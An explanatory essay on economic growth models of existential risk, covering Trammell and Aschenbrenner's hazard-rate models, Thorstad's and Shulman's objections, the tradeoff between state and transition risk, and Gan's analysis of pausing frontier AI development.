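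If sacrifices always worked that well, a planner would never accept a hazard rate of 0.1 percent. With the other parameters unchanged, the best rate today under the balance condition is about 0.005 percent a year, at a cost of three or four percent of consumption. So either real societies fall far short of the planner's standard, as Shulman and Thornley argue, or safety spending becomes much less effective after the first few hundred billion dollars. The simulation shows how the mechanism works, but I wouldn't use 65 percent as a forecast.

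The general pattern of risk rising and then falling is more robust than the specific numbers. In the basic model, society spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks, which doesn't fit the past few decades. Aschenbrenner and Trammell show that with a small change to the hazard function, spending rises gradually while risk is still increasing. In another version, society adds layers of independent safeguards, and the hazard rate eventually falls by 1 percent a year. But some hazard functions, such as a rate proportional to A × x, where α and β are equal, leave no chance of survival even when gamma is above 1.

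Trammell and Aschenbrenner also compare the effects of growth and patience, since people who worry about the far future often argue for a lower discount rate. They describe the two effects as comparable in scale. But with the example's parameters, halving the discount rate late in the simulation cuts the hazard rate by about 43 percent, while doubling the level of technology cuts it by about 13 percent. Growth has the larger effect only if gamma is above 3.

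Technology grows forever in this model, whereas Christiano argued that material progress must level off. But the result still holds if growth slows a great deal. With the example's parameters, survival remains possible as long as technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, even if its growth rate falls towards zero. Even if technology stopped growing three thousand years from now, it would hardly matter in practice, because the hazard rate would by then be only about one in a hundred million a year, well below the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on natural extinction.

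### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for such a fall, but objects that Aschenbrenner's early model treats consumption as the source of danger. That suits climate change, since people burn fuel to consume. But most people who think existential risk is high worry more about engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence, where the danger grows with what people know how to do. Replacing consumption with technology wouldn't obviously rescue the argument, because technology is an input to production in the model and consumption is the output, so a result about one need not hold for the other.

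Thorstad adds that safety research can be dangerous. With current technology, no amount of extra labour will stop a large asteroid, so full protection requires new technology to deflect one. But mining companies and armies could use the same technology, and they might be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft, and that they believe the 2024 model withstands the objection. They don't explain why in the footnote, but the new hazard function includes technology directly, so at any given x, more advanced technology is more dangerous, whatever people use it for. The technology level also covers all inventions, so it can include safety technologies that carry their own risks.

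I think this addresses the wording of the objection better than the underlying concern. Consumption is A × x, so the new hazard function can be rewritten with consumption in place of technology, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does. If people hold their consumption constant, better technology still makes them safer in this model, because β is larger than α. That is believable for a dangerous factory process, which a government can ban with some loss of output, but less so for a pathogen recipe that anyone can download. Banning its use would barely reduce the public's consumption but may not stop a terrorist, so protection has to come from detection, vaccines and policing. The model applies only if spending on these reduces the danger faster than new knowledge increases it.

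## When faster growth adds risk, and the case for slowing one technology

The case for faster growth depends on protection also coming sooner, either because safety technologies advance along with other technologies or because richer people pay for them. In their December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where neither happens and faster growth makes catastrophe certain.

### When safety keeps to its own calendar

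Suppose the hazard rate equals the level of technology times a safety factor that shrinks over time t as (1 + t)^(−2). The factor might represent treaties, institutions and habits that improve however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology grow as (1 + t)^k and compare a k below 1, say 0.5, with a k above 1, say 1.5.

| | Slower technology, k = 0.5 | Faster technology, k = 1.5 |
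|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | (1 + t)^(−1.5) | (1 + t)^(−0.5) |
| Hazard rate at t = 99 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Total hazard up to t = 99 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Cumulative risk over all time | 2 | Infinite |
| Chance of survival | About 14 percent | Zero |

If one unit of time is a thousand years, both societies start with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, which then falls. People in the faster society would see their world becoming steadily safer, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

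This doesn't contradict the earlier result that acceleration lowers cumulative risk, because that result requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Here only the dangerous part speeds up, which also changes the direction of progress. In practice, the effect of faster growth on risk depends on how much of our protection is tied to calendar time and how much to the state of technology.

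In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that AI safety depends partly on how much time researchers have. He expected work on "friendly AI" (FAI), a very powerful AI whose goals are good for people, to need more mathematics and insight than work on unfriendly AI. According to *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response on the same website, his reasoning was that safety insights build on one another, so researchers can't easily divide the work among many teams. An unfriendly AI would be easier to assemble from separate pieces and would benefit more from raw computing power. A richer economy can hire more researchers and buy more computers, but it can't do much to speed up work in which each idea depends on the last.

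Christiano disagreed in the comments. He expected growth to speed up nearly everything people do on purpose, including education, forecasting and collective decision-making, and thought this would help whoever had to decide whether to run a dangerous AI. He also expected that wars would not speed up at the same rate, so there would be fewer of them before AI reached any given level. Yudkowsky replied that people would face the decision at a particular level of scientific knowledge, and that with faster growth they would reach it after less serial thinking. He said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

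Yudkowsky and Christiano each identified something that depends on calendar time rather than on economic growth. Faster growth leaves less time for Yudkowsky's example, a form of protection, to develop before the danger arrives, but it also leaves less time for Christiano's, a source of trouble, to cause harm. The growth models don't determine which effect is larger. But some safety research now needs advanced AI systems to study and work with, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument. The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones.

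### Rivalry and neglect

Growth could also fail to bring safety if rich societies don't spend their wealth on it. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, raised this objection to Aschenbrenner's early model. He argued that by treating safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, the model assumes away nearly all of the problem. A commenter quoted his objection in 2020 in the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019).

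A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, because there would be nobody to fight. After SARS, it would have invested enough in disease surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19 early. But even the largest country gets only a small part of the benefit when it makes the world safer, and politicians care about their own terms of office. Rival states also build dangerous technologies because they fear being conquered. Shulman thinks the world could have both very low risk and high consumption if it solved these problems. Otherwise, getting richer won't help much, because fear of a rival can drive dangerous spending at any level of income.

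Rivalry weakens the argument for growth more than neglect does. Suppose a government behaves like the planner but counts only a tenth of the benefits of safety, because the rest go to foreigners. With the parameters of the 2024 simulation, it would accept a hazard rate at least six times as high as the planner would once it began to act. But the rate would still fall as people got richer, so growth would still help. Richer rivals, however, can also afford larger arsenals and weapons programmes, so wealth may raise the danger as fast as it raises the willingness to pay for safety.

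Actual spending looks much more like neglect than like the planner's choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about 100 million dollars in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this is a large underestimate, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also guard against smaller disasters. Even so, the gap is very large. In a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh reports the economist Charles Jones's calculations of what people should pay to reduce the existential risk from AI. In some of them, spending 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's main calculation under that assumption, the figure is above 8 percent.

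Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. Their conclusion depends on governments weighing safety against consumption sensibly, at least eventually. They write that slower technological progress would lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety benefits of growth. Given Shulman's examples, this is a real possibility, but we can't use the models to estimate how likely it is.

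Even good policy doesn't guarantee that faster growth helps. If gamma is below 1, so that extra consumption loses its value only slowly, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and growth may bring it sooner. With a gamma of 0.5 and the simulation's other values, the planner eventually accepts a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, which gives civilisation an expected 200 more years. Stopping at today's 0.1 percent would have given it about 1,000.

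### When the danger comes from development itself

So far the danger has come from having a technology. In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 models, it comes from developing one. If safety policy stays fixed, the hazard rate at any level of technology is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ (zeta). If society develops technology twice as fast, it spends half as long in any given range of technology levels, but the hazard rate during that time is 2^ζ times as high.

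| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Risk from the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41 percent | Falls by 29 percent |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Nearly triples | Rises by 41 percent |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

At zero, this is pure state risk. At 1, every experiment carries its own risk, however many others are under way. Jones made this assumption in his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, where each step forward is like another pull of the trigger, and again in a 2024 model of AI. Christiano's premise that progress brings problems forward "at almost the same rate" is nearly the same assumption. In Jones's models, it can be best to stop developing technology at some point, but how fast society gets there doesn't affect cumulative risk.

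If ζ is above 1, running two experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other. This could happen if people need to learn from the first before they can run the second safely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ, and it probably varies from one technology to another.

Once a planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1). With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, this limit is 5. Acceleration can help because one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people from every laboratory in a city, so it costs less to do all the risky work while the monitoring is in place. But each laboratory still needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates the saving and that policy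 probably wouldn't have this effect in some other plausible models, so the limit of 5 offers little reassurance.

### The safest rate of growth

If all risk were transition risk, the safest choice would be to stop, because the dangerous experiments would never happen. But if any state risk persists, stopping forever makes catastrophe certain. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A society growing more slowly than that can have more consumption and less risk by speeding up. According to a passage quoted by 2PM, the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

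Suppose, as a simple example that is not from their paper, that the hazard rate is s + c × g², where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the state risk and c × g² is the transition risk. The time a society takes to improve its technology by, say, 1 percent is proportional to 1/g, so the risk it takes for each such improvement is proportional to s/g + c × g. The first term is large when growth is slow, the second is large when growth is fast, and their sum is smallest when they are equal.

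In the 2020 forum discussion, Trammell supposed that the current hazard rate was 1 percent a century and guessed that most of it came from things that already existed, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If "most" meant 80 percent, halting growth would lower the rate only to 0.8 percent. He used the 80 percent figure as an illustration and did not base it on a measurement.

| Growth rate | State risk per century | Transition risk per century | Risk per step, compared with 2 percent growth |
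|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.05 percent | 1.7 times |
| 2 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.2 percent | The same |
| 4 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.8 times |
| 8 percent | 0.8 percent | 3.2 percent | The same |

On these numbers, society should double its growth rate but not let it exceed 8 percent. If state risk instead contributed 0.2 percent and transition risk 0.8 percent, the safest growth rate would be 1 percent and society should slow down.

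The shares may also change. Trammell pointed out in the same discussion that Ord put the risk for the whole century at about 20 percent, mostly from developments he expected later in the century. If much of that danger comes from introducing new technologies, a growth rate that is too slow for today's risks could be too fast for those of 2060.

### Slowing one technology

All of these results are about technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They mention the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto for technological optimism, which might be read as opposing heavy safety rules at any time, and say their paper gives no reason for that view. They advise someone who cares only about cumulative risk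 to support well-targeted safety measures that slow general progress only a little.

Judging by their own simulation, such measures could matter more than speed. In the simulation, a 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, and a ten-year leap in all the world's technology removes about 0.011 of it. Cutting the hazard rate by 2.6 percent at every date would have the same effect. If engineered pathogens made up a quarter of the hazard, making them about a tenth less dangerous would be enough.

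"At every date" is a hard condition to meet, though, because most of the simulated risk lies more than a century away. Temporary bans therefore look much weaker than measures with lasting effects, such as better vaccines or a treaty that holds.

By the same numbers, delaying all technology by a year at today's hazard rate adds about 0.001 to cumulative risk, while cutting the hazard by 1 percent at every date removes 0.0043. So even a targeted measure with this modest but lasting effect would reduce cumulative risk unless it delayed all technology by more than about four years.

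A targeted slowdown must also delay the danger more than the protection. In the earlier example, pathogen engineering arrived in year 20 and vaccines in year 40, which left twenty years of exposure. Rules that delay the pathogens by ten years and the vaccines by five would reduce this to fifteen years, but rules that delay the pathogens by five and the vaccines by ten would increase it to twenty-five. Anyone who proposes to slow a line of research should therefore say which protective work uses the same tools, laboratories and people.

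Biology offers some evidence for holding back dangerous capabilities. Leigh cites a study that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. He concludes that a lack of capability stopped the attackers. That may be changing, since researchers have made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from ordered DNA fragments for about $100,000. Leigh favours screening DNA orders and securing dangerous research to slow the threat, and better diagnostics, disease surveillance and vaccine platforms to speed up the defence. He sees the economic problem as the mix of innovation, because companies profit from new capabilities while most of the benefits of safety go to other people.

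Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers what the growth models imply for science when new knowledge could also help people do harm. He thinks standard models, which seem to fit the data, suggest that societies give safety more priority over growth as they get richer. He sees this as a reason to take seriously the idea that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, all else equal. He also presents Aschenbrenner's opposing case for growing faster. Both views can be right, because a society can benefit from becoming rich sooner and still spend too little on safety now.

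### Pausing AI

Proposals to pace AI development would slow one technology rather than growth as a whole. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan describes four options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Governments could temporarily pause improvements to the most advanced models, or reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. They could also require companies to use older models for AI research, or limit the existential risk each company may create each month.

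Gan models such a slowdown in the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The main numbers come from an AI Futures Project example in which this period lasts eighteen months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Slowing down adds state risk, because people live longer with each AI model, and does not by itself change transition risk. It therefore reduces total risk only if safety research makes the later steps safer by enough to outweigh the added state risk.

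A twelve-month pause at the start would raise the chance of catastrophe slightly, from 75 to about 76 percent, if nobody learned anything about safety during it, and would lower it to 40 percent if safety research continued at its usual rate. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40 percent, which is also an AI Futures Project judgement, so the result is not independent evidence that pausing works. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

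An early pause adds little risk in this scenario because the first model is not very dangerous. By the end of the eighteen months, merely having the latest model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, so pausing then for one month would bring a chance of catastrophe above 40 percent. But later safety research may be more productive because researchers have stronger models to study.

A rival that is catching up also limits how long a delay can last. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. Gan calculates that if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule could keep the delay within a year and also keep the hazard below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. If safety research were as productive as assumed, customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services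 under the cheapest version of a plan in which companies do safety research first and then resume development. That figure excludes any slowdown in the rest of science, which would matter for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument.

Bostrom reached a similar condition in a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety gained outweighs the extra exposure to danger. Gan notes that in one of Bostrom's models, a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. Bostrom's analysis counts the interests of people already alive, who may die before superintelligence can help them, so a long wait has a serious downside for them even if it makes the eventual outcome safer. Someone who also gives full weight to later generations, as Bostrom did in much of his earlier work, would accept a far longer delay for the same reduction in risk.
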